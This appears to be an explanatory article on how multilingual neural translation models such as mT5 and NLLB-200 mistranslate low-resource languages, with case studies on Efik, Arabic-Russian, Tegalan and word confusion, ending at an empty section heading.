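# How multilingual translation models fail on low-resource languages: wrong words, mishandled names and hallucinated content

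## How multilingual translation models are trained and adapted to a new language

Nearly all current machine translation systems are neural networks that learn from parallel data, meaning sentences paired with their translations. A multilingual model handles many languages in one network, so what it learns from a language with plenty of text can carry over to a related language with very little. NLLB-200, a widely used open model that Meta released in 2022, covers about 200 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

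People who need translation for a language that a multilingual model covers badly, or not at all, usually train the model further on whatever parallel data they can gather, often a few thousand sentences and often the New Testament. Such languages are usually called "low-resource". The common threshold, fewer than one million translated sentences, comes from *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind NLLB-200. After the further training, the output tends to be fluent but to go wrong in a few recurring ways: a related word replaces the right one, a technical term loses its meaning, a person's name becomes an ordinary noun, or the translation contains content that the source does not.

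### Writing a translation one token at a time

The models have two parts. An encoder reads the source sentence and turns it into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). A decoder then writes the translation one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the decoder gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability. For a source sentence x and a translation y of T tokens, the probability of the whole translation is the product of the steps:

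p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x), for t = 1 to T

Each token depends on both the source sentence and what the decoder has already written. For example, when a model translating the French sentence "Le chat dort" has produced "The cat", both "sat" and "sleeps" are reasonable continuations in English, and only the source rules out "sat". The dependence on earlier words keeps the output grammatical, but it also means that one early mistake affects everything after it.

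A multilingual model also needs the source and target languages specified. *Beyond English-Centric Multilingual Machine Translation* (Fan, Bhosale and colleagues, 2020) describes M2M-100, NLLB's predecessor, which uses two special tokens, one that identifies the source language for the encoder and one that identifies the target language for the decoder. NLLB-200 follows the same scheme, with codes such as swh_Latn for Swahili in Latin script.

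Choosing the most likely token at every step does not always produce the most likely sentence. Most systems therefore use beam search, which keeps several promising partial translations (five in M2M-100), extends each by a token, keeps the best of the results, and repeats until the sentences end. The gain can be large. In a German-to-English experiment in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015), keeping twelve candidates instead of one raised the same system's BLEU, an overlap score explained below, from 22.3 to 25.0.

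A model's vocabulary has a fixed size, and no list of whole words could hold every name, compound and inflected form in a hundred languages, so the standard solution is to build words from smaller pieces. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) describes a method that starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new symbol. Common words end up whole, while rare ones stay in fragments. One of the paper's English-to-Russian systems splits the surname Mirzayeva into Mir, za and yeva, then writes it in Cyrillic piece by piece as Мир, за, ева. It can do this even if the name never occurred in training.

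Word pieces enter the vocabulary according to how frequent they are, which puts small languages at a disadvantage. If a language makes up little of the sample, its words are split almost into single letters, and the decoder has to build each word in many small steps. Costa-jussà and colleagues countered this by oversampling small languages and choosing a vocabulary of 256,000 entries. *From SALAMANDRA to SALAMANDRATA* (2025) reports that this vocabulary averages 2.00 tokens per word on the language pairs of WMT25, a 2025 translation competition. Even for a large language like Chinese, the vocabulary lacks at least 26 very common characters, according to the forum tutorial *Finetuning and Curating NLLB-200 with OpenNMT-py*, which explains how to add them.

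### BLEU, chrF and the MQM error types

BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the word sequences it shares with a human reference translation. chrF does the same with character sequences, so a correct stem with a wrong ending still earns partial credit. Its variant chrF++ also counts single words and word pairs. The choice of metric matters for languages that put a lot of grammar into long words. *A Few Thousand Translations Go a Long Way!* (Adelani, Alabi and colleagues, 2022) adapted M2M-100 to isiZulu and got a BLEU of 21.0 into isiZulu and 37.8 out of it, which suggests a large difference in quality. The chrF scores for the same two directions are much closer, at 51.2 and 55.5.

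Both scores measure overlap in form, and neither identifies what went wrong, so researchers ask people to read the output. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators mark each error by type and severity. Four types come up repeatedly with low-resource languages: mistranslations, which misrepresent the source; additions, which have no counterpart in the source; omissions, which leave out part of the source; and untranslated errors, which are source text left in the output.

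### Two kinds of pretraining

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, which uses a very large amount of general data. Two pretrained multilingual models can have learned quite different things in this phase.

mT5, from Google, learns by filling gaps. Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020), in *mT5*, collected web pages in 101 languages from 71 monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. During training they hide 15 percent of the tokens, in runs of three on average, and the model has to restore them. Given "She bought a kilo of ___ at the market", it learns to favour words that fit. Nothing in this procedure pairs a sentence with its translation, so the model has had no practice at translating when pretraining ends. To keep the small languages from vanishing, Xue and colleagues draw text from each language in proportion to its number of examples raised to the power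 0.3. A language with a thousandth of another's text then comes up about an eighth as often.

M2M-100 and NLLB-200 learn from translation itself. For most languages the difficulty is finding enough of it, and the NLLB-200 team drew on three sources:

- public parallel data for 661 language pairs;
- "mined" data for 784 pairs, which software finds on the web by looking for sentences in two languages whose vectors lie close together;
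- back-translated data for 261 directions.

| | mT5 | M2M-100 | NLLB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2020 | 2020 | 2022 |
| Task in pretraining | Fill gaps in text | Translate | Translate |
| Languages | 101 | 100 | 202 |
| Data | About 1 trillion tokens of web text | 7.5 billion training sentences | Over 18 billion sentence pairs, across 2,440 directions |
| Parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) | 300 million to 13 billion | 418 million to 15.4 billion | 600 million to 54.5 billion |
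| Vocabulary | 250,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |

Back-translation turns monolingual text into training pairs. To improve a system that translates English into German, an existing model translates real German sentences into English, and the system trains with the machine-translated English as the source and the real German as the target. The decoder therefore still learns from human-written text. Sennrich and colleagues, who introduced the method for neural systems, gained 2.7 BLEU on average for Turkish to English, where they had only 320,000 parallel sentences. They also tried pairing each monolingual sentence with an empty source, which takes less computation. This gained 0.6 BLEU, but they had to limit the number of such examples because too many make the network stop relying on the source.

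The extra data greatly improved translation for the smallest languages, but more so into English than from it. Costa-jussà and colleagues looked at 84 languages with fewer than 100,000 public sentence pairs. For translation into English, mined data added 12.5 chrF++ points and back-translation added another 6.1. For translation from English, the gains were 4.7 and 1.9. Translating into a rare language is harder than translating from one, and back-translation helps least when the model that produces the synthetic text is poor.

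The same team tested whether gap-filling prepares a model well for translation. In an experiment with 53 languages, a model trained first to repair damaged monolingual sentences and then to translate scored lower than a model trained only to translate, by 0.7 chrF++ points out of English and 1.2 into English. Training on both tasks at once helped, especially for the smallest languages. But the benefit disappeared when back-translated data was added, and the final NLLB-200 was trained on translation alone.

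### Fine-tuning on a few thousand sentences

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller dataset. It still aims to raise the probability of the human translation, but it changes the model's weights in smaller steps and stops before the model memorises its few examples.

Adelani and colleagues provide the best evidence of how little data this takes. They commissioned or collected news translations for 16 African languages, mostly between 2,000 and 7,000 sentence pairs each, and fine-tuned several pretrained models on them. M2M-100 averaged 15.4 BLEU when translating into the African languages and 17.7 when translating out of them, compared with 7.2 and 10.8 for mT5. For the three language pairs where they varied the amount of data, fine-tuning M2M-100 on 2,500 news sentences was enough to beat a model trained from scratch on far more text, most of it religious.

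They attribute M2M-100's lead to its pretraining on translation, which probably explains much of it but not all. Language coverage also contributes, since M2M-100 includes eight of the 16 languages and mT5 only five. In translation into the eight languages that neither model includes, M2M-100 leads by about 6 BLEU on average, compared with about 10 for the other eight. The smaller lead also varies by language. M2M-100 scored 22.7 into Bambara and mT5 1.5, but mT5 was marginally ahead into Nigerian Pidgin. mBART50, which they also class as a language model, covers only two African languages but averaged 13.2 into the African languages, much closer to M2M-100 than to mT5, so some of mT5's weakness is evidently specific to mT5 rather than common to language models.

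M2M-100 and NLLB-200 use language codes, so when a new language has no code, researchers usually borrow one from another language. Adelani and colleagues gave each missing language the code of a language that M2M-100 supported but their study did not need. mT5 has no language codes and learns the translation direction from the training examples, according to *Advancing Bangla Machine Translation Through Informal Datasets* (2025).

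Ntohsi, Tuyishimire and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Initialization for Unseen Low-resource Languages in Multilingual NMT*, compared borrowing with a more principled alternative for Limbum, a language of Cameroon that NLLB-200 does not include. They fine-tuned the 600-million-parameter version on 7,070 Limbum-English pairs, once under Swahili's code and once under a new code whose starting vector was the average of the vectors for Swahili, Luganda and Lingala:

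e(Limbum) = ⅓ · [e(Swahili) + e(Luganda) + e(Lingala)]

The borrowed code gave a chrF++ of 47.3 and the averaged one 46.7, a difference well within the noise. The two runs also followed slightly different training schedules, so the comparison is not exact. Starting from the pretrained model mattered far more than the choice of code. A new model trained only on the Limbum data scored 14.5, and NLLB-200 without fine-tuning scored 12.5 on Limbum.

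More training data still improved the score. It was 20.4 with 707 training pairs, 32.1 with 1,768 and 39.3 with 3,535, and the last doubling added another seven points, so the score was still rising when the data ran out. The figure of 47 needs qualifying, though, because most of the training and test sentences are verses from the same New Testament. Both versions scored about 48 on the verses but only about 25 on the test entries from a Limbum dictionary.

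### What "low-resource" covers

A threshold of one million sentence pairs puts very different languages under one label. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, who work at Meta on the successor to NLLB-200, call the definition somewhat arbitrary and split it up. In their scheme a language is:

- high-resource above 50 million pairs, and mid-resource from 1 million;
- low-resource from 40,000 to 1 million;
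- extremely low-resource from 1,000 to 40,000;
- zero-resource below 1,000.

The researchers see translation quality change at 40,000 sentence pairs, roughly a Bible plus one other source. But the number of pairs is an imperfect guide to quality. Some languages with under 1,000 pairs translate well, probably because they closely resemble a large language. A few with over a million translate badly, and likely causes include poor or narrow data and a script that the model's vocabulary splits up badly.

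Translation quality can differ widely between low-resource languages, even with similar amounts of training data. In their experiments on African news, Adelani and colleagues had 2,100 training pairs for Setswana and 2,287 for Mossi. Fine-tuned M2M-100 reached 24.7 BLEU into Setswana, which was part of its pretraining, and 1.0 into Mossi, which was not. Nigerian Pidgin was also new to the model but scored 33.9, helped by its closeness to English. Pidgin has about 75 million speakers, so a low-resource language can also be widely spoken.

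The kind of training text matters as much as the amount. For Ghomálá', a model trained only on religious text lost over 95 percent of its BLEU score when it was tested on news instead of scripture. The largest parallel text in that language is a New Testament of 8,000 verses. For isiZulu, which has 667,000 pairs of religious text, the loss was 67 percent.

### Models in use in 2026

mT5 and NLLB-200 are old by the standards of the field, and researchers still reach for them. The Limbum work dates from August 2026, and in the same year Edet, Awak and colleagues (2026), in *Developing an English-Efik Corpus and Machine Translation System for Digitization Inclusion*, fine-tuned both models for Efik, a language of southeastern Nigeria.

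Most newer open translation models start from a general language model, which has a decoder but no separate encoder, and specialise it for translation. *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) lists Tower-Plus (27 languages), GemmaX2 and Seed-X (28 each), Tencent's Hunyuan-MT (33) and Google's TranslateGemma (55), alongside its own MiLMMT-46 (46). This limited coverage partly explains why NLLB-200 has lasted, since none of these models can replace it for most of its 202 languages. There are exceptions, such as Wolof and Fulani, for which TranslateGemma clearly improves on its underlying general model, according to *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026).

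Omnilingual MT, from March 2026, has by far the widest coverage. It comes as a decoder-only model built on Meta's Llama 3 and as an encoder-decoder model in the NLLB line. Alastruey and colleagues report that their versions with 1 to 8 billion parameters match or beat a general language model with 70 billion, so size is a poor substitute for specialisation here. The system gives usable signal when translating from 1,600 languages and into about 1,200, but by their own measure it handles only a little over 400 well enough to count as understanding them. They also tested existing models on translating the Bible from English into 1,560 languages. Many failed to write anything close to the target language, even when they could make sense of it as a source.

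## What mT5 and NLLB get wrong after fine-tuning on Efik

Most of the text that pairs Efik with English is religious, so Edet and colleagues built a corpus of 13,865 sentence pairs, mainly in everyday language. They used it to fine-tune NLLB-200 and mT5-small, the smallest version of mT5. They trained on 10,398 pairs, used 1,387 to monitor progress and kept 2,080 for the final test. They also printed both models' translations side by side, so readers can trace individual errors back to the Efik words.

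### The corpus and the scores

The English sentences came first. A large language model generated some from prompts that asked for short sentences on varied subjects, linguists and native speakers wrote others, and the rest came from a printed Efik dictionary. Of the original 14,000, 7,245 are daily conversation, 475 are about health and 289 are about education.

Six native speakers and two linguists, who were told to write natural Efik and avoid word-for-word renderings, then translated the sentences. At least two other people reviewed each translation, and a linguist settled disagreements. The sentences are short. Edet and colleagues give the average length as about six words in English and five in Efik, although their word totals work out to a little over seven in both languages.

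| | English to Efik, BLEU | chrF | Efik to English, BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT5-small before fine-tuning | 0.01 | 2.61 | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| NLLB-200 before fine-tuning | 0.11 | 10.95 | 0.22 | 15.16 |
| mT5-small after | 14.32 | 35.55 | 18.87 | 36.73 |
| NLLB-200 after | 26.64 | 51.04 | 31.21 | 47.92 |

Before fine-tuning, neither model could translate Efik, and NLLB-200 does not include the language. In *English - Efik (NLLB-200 Distilled)*, the documentation for another fine-tuned Efik model, luel reports using the language code for Igbo in place of one for Efik.

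After fine-tuning, NLLB-200 scores about 12 BLEU higher than mT5 in each direction. Earlier Efik systems scored between 33 and 36 BLEU, but those scores are not comparable because they come from different test sets, at least one of them religious.

### William Otu and the oil company

One of the test sentences is *William Otu ekedi akwa owo ke akamba usiakifia aran ison ke Lagos*. The English reference is "William Otu was a seasoned manager at a big oil company in Lagos". mT5-small translated the Efik as "William group was a very heavy trader in the mining companies", and NLLB-200 translated it as "William Otu was a senior official in the Lagos oil company".

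mT5-small produced "William group" by translating the surname Otu as if it were the ordinary Efik noun *otu* ("group"), despite the capital letter and the first name before it. The noun also appears in *otu owo*, "a group of people", which can mean an audience or a population.

"Mining" probably has a similar origin. The phrase for petroleum, *aran ison*, literally means "oil of the earth". *Aran* is any kind of oil, including cooking oil, and *ison* is the earth, a meaning that *Appendix: Cross River etymologies* takes from Goldie's 1874 Efik dictionary. mT5-small seems to have kept the meaning "earth" and lost "oil", since a company that has to do with the earth could well be a mining company. This can't be confirmed from the output alone, but it is a simpler explanation than a random mistake.

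The manager is a different case because the Efik sentence doesn't mention one. The translator, instructed to use natural Efik, chose *akwa owo*, which means "big person" in the sense of someone important, so the detail in "seasoned manager" was already missing from the models' input. NLLB-200's "senior official" is about as close as a translation of the Efik could get. mT5-small apparently interpreted *akwa* as physical size, which would explain "very heavy", but nothing in the source suggests the trader in its output. It also left out Lagos and turned one company into several.

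NLLB-200 made smaller mistakes in the same sentence. It dropped *akamba* ("big") and turned an oil company in Lagos into "the Lagos oil company", which sounds like one particular firm.

### The basket of tomatoes

The other Efik-to-English example is longer, and most of its phrases show a difference between the two models.

| Efik | Literal meaning | Reference | mT5-small | NLLB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
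| *Udia usenubok amakebe* | morning food had passed | After breakfast | The morning went down | After breakfast |
| *mmo eworo anwa* | they went outside | they went outside | they went | they set off |
| *ndinwam ekpri eyeneka esie* | to help his or her little sibling | to help his younger brother | to help his little sister | to help his younger brother |
| *ndimen akpasa nya inwañ mbakara kiet* | to carry a basket of tomatoes | carry a basket of tomatoes | pick up a basket of yams | carry a basket of tomatoes |
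| *nka efe urua* | to the market shed | to the stall | to the market | to the stall |

mT5-small's "sister" is a valid translation of *eyeneka*, which means a sibling of either sex. Edet and colleagues' own corpus uses *eyeneka mi* for "my sister". Nothing else in the Efik sentence indicates the sibling's sex, so NLLB-200's "brother" matched the reference by chance. The match still raises its BLEU and chrF scores.

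mT5-small made a real error when it translated the Efik for "tomatoes" as "yams". The Efik is a phrase of several words, the last of which, *mbakara*, means "European" or "white person", so a model that hasn't learned the whole phrase can't easily work out its meaning from the parts. Yams, like tomatoes, are a crop that people carry to market in baskets, and words used in similar contexts are easy to confuse.

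mT5-small appears to have translated only one part of three expressions in the two sentences. "Morning food" became "morning", "earth oil" became "mining" and "market shed" became "market". These translations are wrong but still related to the source. NLLB-200 translated all three expressions correctly, but its "set off" leaves out that they went outside.

### Into Efik

NLLB-200's translation of "My mother is very sick and she is in the hospital" matched the reference exactly. mT5-small left out *eti eti* ("very") and got both verbs wrong, writing *osoño* for *odoño* ("is sick") and *odioño* for *odu* ("is"). Both wrong forms closely resemble *odoño*, so these errors may come from similar spellings, unlike the errors of meaning in the model's English output.

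The last example is a question about whether someone is carrying an umbrella for the rain or "just to look fancy". According to Edet and colleagues, mT5-small's translation contains irrelevant content and poorly chosen words from the start. NLLB-200 translates the umbrella and the rain correctly but renders "fancy" as *okposoñ ñkpo*, roughly "a strong thing". The researchers find that both models struggle with idioms, inflected forms and longer sentences, partly because some English terms have no direct Efik equivalent.

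### Pretraining, size and training settings

NLLB-200 is clearly the better of these two fine-tuned models, but the study provides much less evidence about why, because the models differ in several ways.

The most obvious is pretraining, since mT5-small had to learn both the task of translation and the Efik language from the same 10,398 pairs.

The two models probably differ in size too. Edet and colleagues do not state which version of NLLB-200 they used. The first author has also published an Efik model online, and its documentation, *Efik ↔ English Translation Model* by offiongbassey, lists the 600-million-parameter version as the base. That model comes from a separate run on more than 18,000 pairs, so it suggests which size the study used but doesn't prove it. mT5-small has 300 million parameters, half as many as that version, and about 256 million of them store its vocabulary of 250,000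 entries, each with two vectors of 512 numbers. This leaves fewer than 50 million for the rest of the network, compared with about 350 million in the 600-million-parameter NLLB-200.

The training settings also differed. mT5-small made 20 passes through the data with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) of 0.0001, while NLLB-200 made six passes at a fifth of that rate. Each model normally needs its own settings, but the differences make it harder to credit the result to any one cause.

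Edet and colleagues inspected a sample of the test set by hand, but printed only four selected sentences and gave no counts of errors by type. They acknowledge that their human evaluation was small. These examples can't show how often mT5-small mistranslates a surname, or whether NLLB-200 does the same elsewhere in the test set.

The partly machine-written English is a lesser problem for the comparison, since both models were tested on the same data. But it probably makes the test easier. A language model given similar prompts tends to write similar sentences, and removing exact duplicates can leave close variants in both the training and the test data. The scores may overstate how well the models translate longer or more specialised text.

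### The same models at several sizes

A study of a very different language pair better separates the effects of model size and pretraining. Arabov (2026), in *Benchmarking Arabic–Russian Machine Translation*, fine-tuned three sizes of mT5 and two of NLLB-200 on 20,000 sentence pairs and tested them on 5,000. In the table below, models of similar size are next to each other. COMET is a neural network's estimate of how well a translation preserves meaning, and "too short" means less than 30 percent of the reference's length.

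| Model | Parameters | Fine-tuning method | BLEU | COMET | Too short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT5-small | 300 million | All weights | 1.5 | 0.280 | 48.0% |
| mT5-base | 580 million | LoRA | 6.5 | 0.564 | 1.0% |
| NLLB-200 | 600 million | LoRA | 15.4 | 0.726 | 0.9% |
| mT5-large | 1.2 billion | QLoRA | 11.3 | 0.682 | 0.4% |
| NLLB-200 | 1.3 billion | QLoRA | 16.3 | 0.738 | 1.1% |

Very short output is a problem for mT5-small but not for mT5-base. It affects 48 percent of mT5-small's translations across the whole test set. The 32 percent reported in Arabov's abstract covers only the model's 50 worst translations.

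In both printed examples, mT5-small's output is essentially the placeholder that marks a gap in its pretraining text. This suggests that the model was still filling gaps and had not yet learned to translate. Arabov suspects a less basic cause, either the complexity of Arabic word forms or the model's difficulty with long sentences.

Size may not be the only reason for this. Arabov trained the larger models with LoRA and QLoRA, at learning rates four to six times that of mT5-small, so the training method changed along with the size. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, and QLoRA does the same with the original weights compressed. mT5-small was also trained on fewer examples than in the Efik study, about 60,000 compared with about 208,000, counting repeats, and at half the learning rate. The Efik version produced whole sentences, even if they were wrong,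 so more training can apparently fix the collapse without a bigger model.

Comparing models of similar size tells us more about pretraining. mT5-base and the smaller NLLB-200 have nearly the same number of parameters, and Arabov trained them with the same method and almost the same settings, but NLLB-200 leads by about 9 BLEU. The lead shrinks to 5 at the next size up, but mT5-large still scores lower than an NLLB-200 half its size. Model size alone evidently can't explain mT5's weakness.

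It is less certain how far this applies to Efik, because Arabic and Russian are low-resource only in this experiment. The full corpus has 15.47 million pairs, but Arabov used 20,000 because of limited computing power. NLLB-200 had already learned to translate both languages in pretraining, but had to learn Efik from scratch. Its advantage over mT5 should therefore be larger in the Arabic-Russian test. The methods may also favour NLLB-200, since three passes with LoRA give mT5 little opportunity to learn a new task.

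Arabov's error categories don't show whether wrong words become rarer as models get larger. Nearly all of each model's 50 worst translations that aren't too short or too long fall under "low overlap", meaning they share few characters with the reference. Arabov picked those translations for their low BLEU, so low overlap is almost guaranteed. The category also includes correct paraphrases.

mT5-base, which is twice the size of mT5-small, wrote "thousands" in otherwise fluent Russian where the source has architects spending hundreds of hours. In another case, the speaker in the Arabic source mentions how they work and then offers *The Lion King* as an example. The 1.3-billion-parameter NLLB-200 translated the first part but left out the film. The reference contains only the second part, so even a complete translation would have lost points.

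### Untranslated words in Tegalan

*Benchmarking Transformer Models for Low-Resource Language Translation* (Af'idah, Handayani and Wikaningtyas, 2026) compares mT5 and NLLB-200 on translation into Indonesian from Tegalan, a variety of Javanese from the north coast of Central Java. It avoids one weakness of the Efik study by giving both models the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the training data, but it does not state the models' sizes.

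NLLB-200 beat mT5 on BLEU in all three comparisons. It scored 35.4 to mT5's 23.6 with 7,138 pairs from everyday conversation, 79.6 to 72.3 with 12,503 pairs from news, and 85.5 to 79.4 with the two sets combined. The gap roughly halves as the data grows, possibly because mT5 needs some of the data just to learn how to translate. But the two sets also differ in style and sentence length, which could also explain the change.

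mT5's typical error here is to leave a word as it is. Given a sentence about someone trying to sleep on the floor, it kept the Tegalan *turu*, "sleep", and *nang*, "on", in the middle of an Indonesian sentence. NLLB-200 translated both. Tegalan and Indonesian share many words (*lantai*, "floor", is the same in both), so copying is often correct, and a model with little training can overuse it. Between Efik and English the same habit would rarely pay off, and none of mT5-small's printed English translations contains a leftover Efik word. The kind of error therefore depends on the language pair as well as on the model.

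On the conversation data, mBART-50, the third model in the comparison, scored 55.5 BLEU, 20 points more than NLLB-200, which complicates the case for translation pretraining. But NLLB-200 did better on the same data by a second measure, which counts the edits needed to turn a model's output into the reference translation. This disagreement is a reason to be cautious about exact margins in small studies like this one.

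Together, the Efik and Arabic-Russian results make pretraining the most likely reason for much of NLLB-200's lead on Efik, though mT5-small's size and the training settings probably widened it. These factors explain the scores better than they explain individual errors. It is unknown, for example, whether a larger mT5 would still write "William group". Fine-tuning mT5-base and the 600-million-parameter NLLB-200 on the same 10,398 Efik pairs, then counting each type of error over the whole test set, would answer much of this question.

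## Wrong word choice

mT5-small mistranslated the Efik for "tomatoes" as "yams", another food. The two words are distributionally similar, meaning that they occur in similar contexts. Bapna, Caswell and colleagues found in *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) that confusing such words is the most common error in models that have no parallel data for a language. Wrong words also come from source words with several senses, from larger languages related to the target, and from compounds that a model translates piece by piece.

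### How a model learns a category but not the word

Suppose a multilingual model learns Akan, a language of Ghana, from monolingual text alone, by filling gaps. From parallel data it also learns to translate between English and a hundred other languages. It can then translate Akan without ever having seen a translated Akan sentence, roughly as follows:

1. The model meets the Akan word for "lion" in sentences about hunting, dead goats and frightened villagers. To fill gaps in such sentences it has to predict which words fit, so it gives similar vectors to all the words that do.
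2. The languages share one network, and sentences about the same subject tend to get similar vectors in all of them. The Akan word therefore ends up near the English words "lion", "tiger", "hyena" and "leopard".
3. During translation, the decoder divides most of the probability among these English words.
4. Only a context that suits one animal, such as a mention of a mane or stripes, can settle which word is right. Most sentences about lions contain nothing of the kind.

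More training on the same sentences may not help. If the names of five dangerous animals fit a gap equally well, the best prediction gives each a probability of 0.2, for a loss of −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. A model that has learned only that the missing word names a dangerous animal can match the loss of a model that has learned what all five words mean. In the extreme case, if two Akan words occurred in exactly the same contexts, the model could swap their English translations and still fill gaps in Akan text just as well, so the training would not favour the right pairing.

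A translated sentence removes the ambiguity. When the source contains the Akan word and the reference contains "lion", giving "lion" a probability of 0.2 still produces a loss of 1.6, but the model can now bring the loss close to zero by linking the two words. Jones, Caswell and colleagues point out in *Bilex Rx* (2023) that without parallel data, a model needs a large amount of monolingual text to learn a word's contexts in enough detail to find its translation.

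Bapna and colleagues compare the problem to the study of Etruscan, a language that died out about 2,000 years ago. Some 13,000 inscriptions survive, but only one short tablet has a parallel text. Scholars have worked out the numerals from one to ten with some certainty, except for four and six. They know that *huθ* and *śa* are the two missing numbers, but no inscription shows which is which.

Fine-tuning on translated sentences helps, but not with every word. In a corpus as small as the 10,398 Efik training pairs, many words can occur only once or twice. If a word never occurs there, a model that wasn't pretrained on Efik can use only the word's spelling and the rest of the sentence to translate it.

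### Lions, colours and the English language

Researchers knew about this weakness before they tried to cover a thousand languages. Arthur, Neubig and Nakamura reported in *Incorporating Discrete Translation Lexicons into Neural Machine Translation* (2016) that neural models swap rare content words for similar ones.

Bapna and colleagues at Google gave the first large account of wrong word choice in low-resource languages. They used parallel data for about 100 languages and monolingual web text for more than 1,000 others. Their test set included the sentence "I believe a lion is stronger than a tiger", which translators had put into each test language. The table shows how a model with 6 billion parameters translated it back into English.

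| Source language | "Lion" became | "Stronger" became | "Tiger" became |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akan | hyena | hotter | elephant |
| Dhivehi (Maldives) | lion | stronger | miniature crocodile |
| Meiteilon (northeastern India) | snake | stronger | crocodile |
| Fulfulde (West Africa) | rabbit | stronger | squirrel |
| Dogri (northern India) | seizures | more severe | epilepsy |

All five outputs, even the one about seizures and epilepsy, are grammatical comparisons between two things of the same kind. The model kept the sentence's structure but mistranslated the nouns.

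Bapna and colleagues were surprised to find that many of the wrong translations are strings to which a language model would assign low probability. The decoder therefore doesn't seem to be simply falling back on familiar English. In one example, the lion's opponent becomes a miniature crocodile, which a decoder that ignored the source would be unlikely to produce because "tiger" is far more likely in English. The source word apparently narrows the choice, but not enough to produce the right translation.

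The errors mostly affect nouns, especially animals, colours and times of day. They also affect adjectives, but rarely verbs. In other Akan sentences a dog became a crocodile, a lighthouse became a synagogue, and night became afternoon. Bapna and colleagues don't explain why verbs are less affected. It may be because verbs differ more in the subjects and objects they take, which makes their contexts easier to tell apart.

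The model was good at "red", mediocre at "yellow" and poor at "orange". This matches a well-known finding in linguistics that languages tend to acquire a word for red early and one for orange late. Some of the errors may therefore have begun with the human translators. A translator whose language has no settled word for orange has to write something else, so the model's "fire red" from Quechua and "saffron" from Sanskrit could be accurate translations of what the translator wrote. The same may be true of a Sanskrit recipe in which "cheese and butter" came back as "curd and yogurt".

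When translating out of English, the model rendered "English Language" as the name of the target language for about a quarter of the languages. In Tsonga, for example, it produced *ririmi ra xitsonga* ("the Tsonga language"). Tsonga writers mention their own language in much the same contexts as English writers mention English, so the two phrases are distributionally similar despite their different meanings.

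### Hit rates for common and rare words

To measure the problem, Bapna and colleagues counted how many words of the reference translation also appear in the model's output. They call this share the hit rate. For a chosen set of words B, reference translations rᵢ and model translations hᵢ, it is

hit rate = Σᵢ Σₜ 1[t ∈ B and t ∈ hᵢ] / Σᵢ Σₜ 1[t ∈ B]

where t runs over the words of rᵢ, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't.

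For example, the Fulfulde translation in the table above is "I think a rabbit is stronger than a squirrel". If B consists of the common words "I", "is" and "than", all three appear in both the reference and the output, so the hit rate is 3/3, or 100 percent. If B consists of "lion", "stronger" and "tiger", the output contains only "stronger", so the hit rate is 1/3, or 33 percent.

The researchers sorted the 8,000 most common words of English web text into four bands by frequency. They calculated a hit rate for each band over about 1,200 sentences per language, all translated into English. The table shows results for six of the 35 languages they report.

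| Language | Monolingual sentences | chrF | 125 commonest words | Words 126–500 | Words 501–2,000 | Words 2,001–8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfulde | 86,000 | 40.7 | 66% | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| Bambara | 187,000 | 35.8 | 57% | 34% | 30% | 22% |
| Akan | 1 million | 36.1 | 57% | 34% | 30% | 24% |
| Ilocano | 3 million | 43.5 | 41% | 39% | 42% | 41% |
| Maithili | 1 million | 61.4 | 68% | 66% | 67% | 62% |
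| Adyghe | 296,000 | 55.2 | 56% | 63% | 67% | 65% |

The hit rate is lower for the rarest band of words than for the most common in 32 of the 35 languages. Fulfulde has the steepest fall, from 66 to 26 percent, and it is also the language in which Bapna and colleagues had noticed several confusions of this kind while reading the output. But Ilocano, a language of the Philippines, stays level, and Adyghe, from the Caucasus, does better on rarer words than on the most common ones.

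Fulfulde's chrF of 40.7 barely reflects the problem, and a comparison with Ilocano shows why. The two languages' chrF scores are less than three points apart. The 125 most common words, mostly function words such as "the" and "of", make up more than half of all the words counted. Across all four bands, Fulfulde's hit rate is about 51 percent and Ilocano's is 41. But Ilocano's hit rate is much higher on the rarest band, which contains many of the words that identify what a sentence is about.

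The amount of monolingual text explains only part of the variation. Pattani Malay, spoken in southern Thailand, had only 7,000 sentences but a hit rate of 62 percent on the rarest band, almost certainly because it resembles standard Malay. A model can learn a word like "lion" from parallel data in a well-resourced language and recognise it in a close relative. Fulfulde has no well-resourced close relative.

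The hit rate is also an imperfect measure of word confusion, because it counts good synonyms and omitted words as misses. The share of misses, 74 percent for Fulfulde's rarest band, is therefore only an upper limit on how often the model confuses one word with another.

### Words with several senses

A model that has learned every translation of a word can still choose the wrong one for a sentence. The German *Schlange*, for example, can mean a snake or a queue. Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018), in *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*, tested German-to-English models on 6,330 sentences containing such nouns. Their better model, a Transformer like mT5 and NLLB-200, translated about 85 percent of the nouns in the right sense after training on 5.9 million sentence pairs. About 81 percent of its errors involved senses with fewer than 2,000 examples in the training data.

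The experiment also suggests where in the network the choice happens. At each step, the decoder gives every source word a weight, called attention, that determines how much the word influences the next token. When translating an ambiguous noun, the decoder gave the noun itself an average weight of 0.74, compared with 0.69 for nouns in general. Tang and colleagues had expected it to put more weight on the context, which shows which sense applies. They conclude that the encoder has already worked the context into the noun's vector.

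If this also holds for low-resource languages, the two translation directions have different weak points. When the source is the new language, the encoder has to learn from the fine-tuning data how context separates the senses, and a corpus of a few thousand sentences can't contain 2,000 examples of more than a few senses. When the source is English, the encoder has already been trained on plenty of examples, but the decoder still needs examples of a separate target word for each sense. A model trained on only one translation of "light", for instance, will probably use it both for a lamp and for a suitcase that weighs little.

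### Gujarati and Hindi words in Bhili

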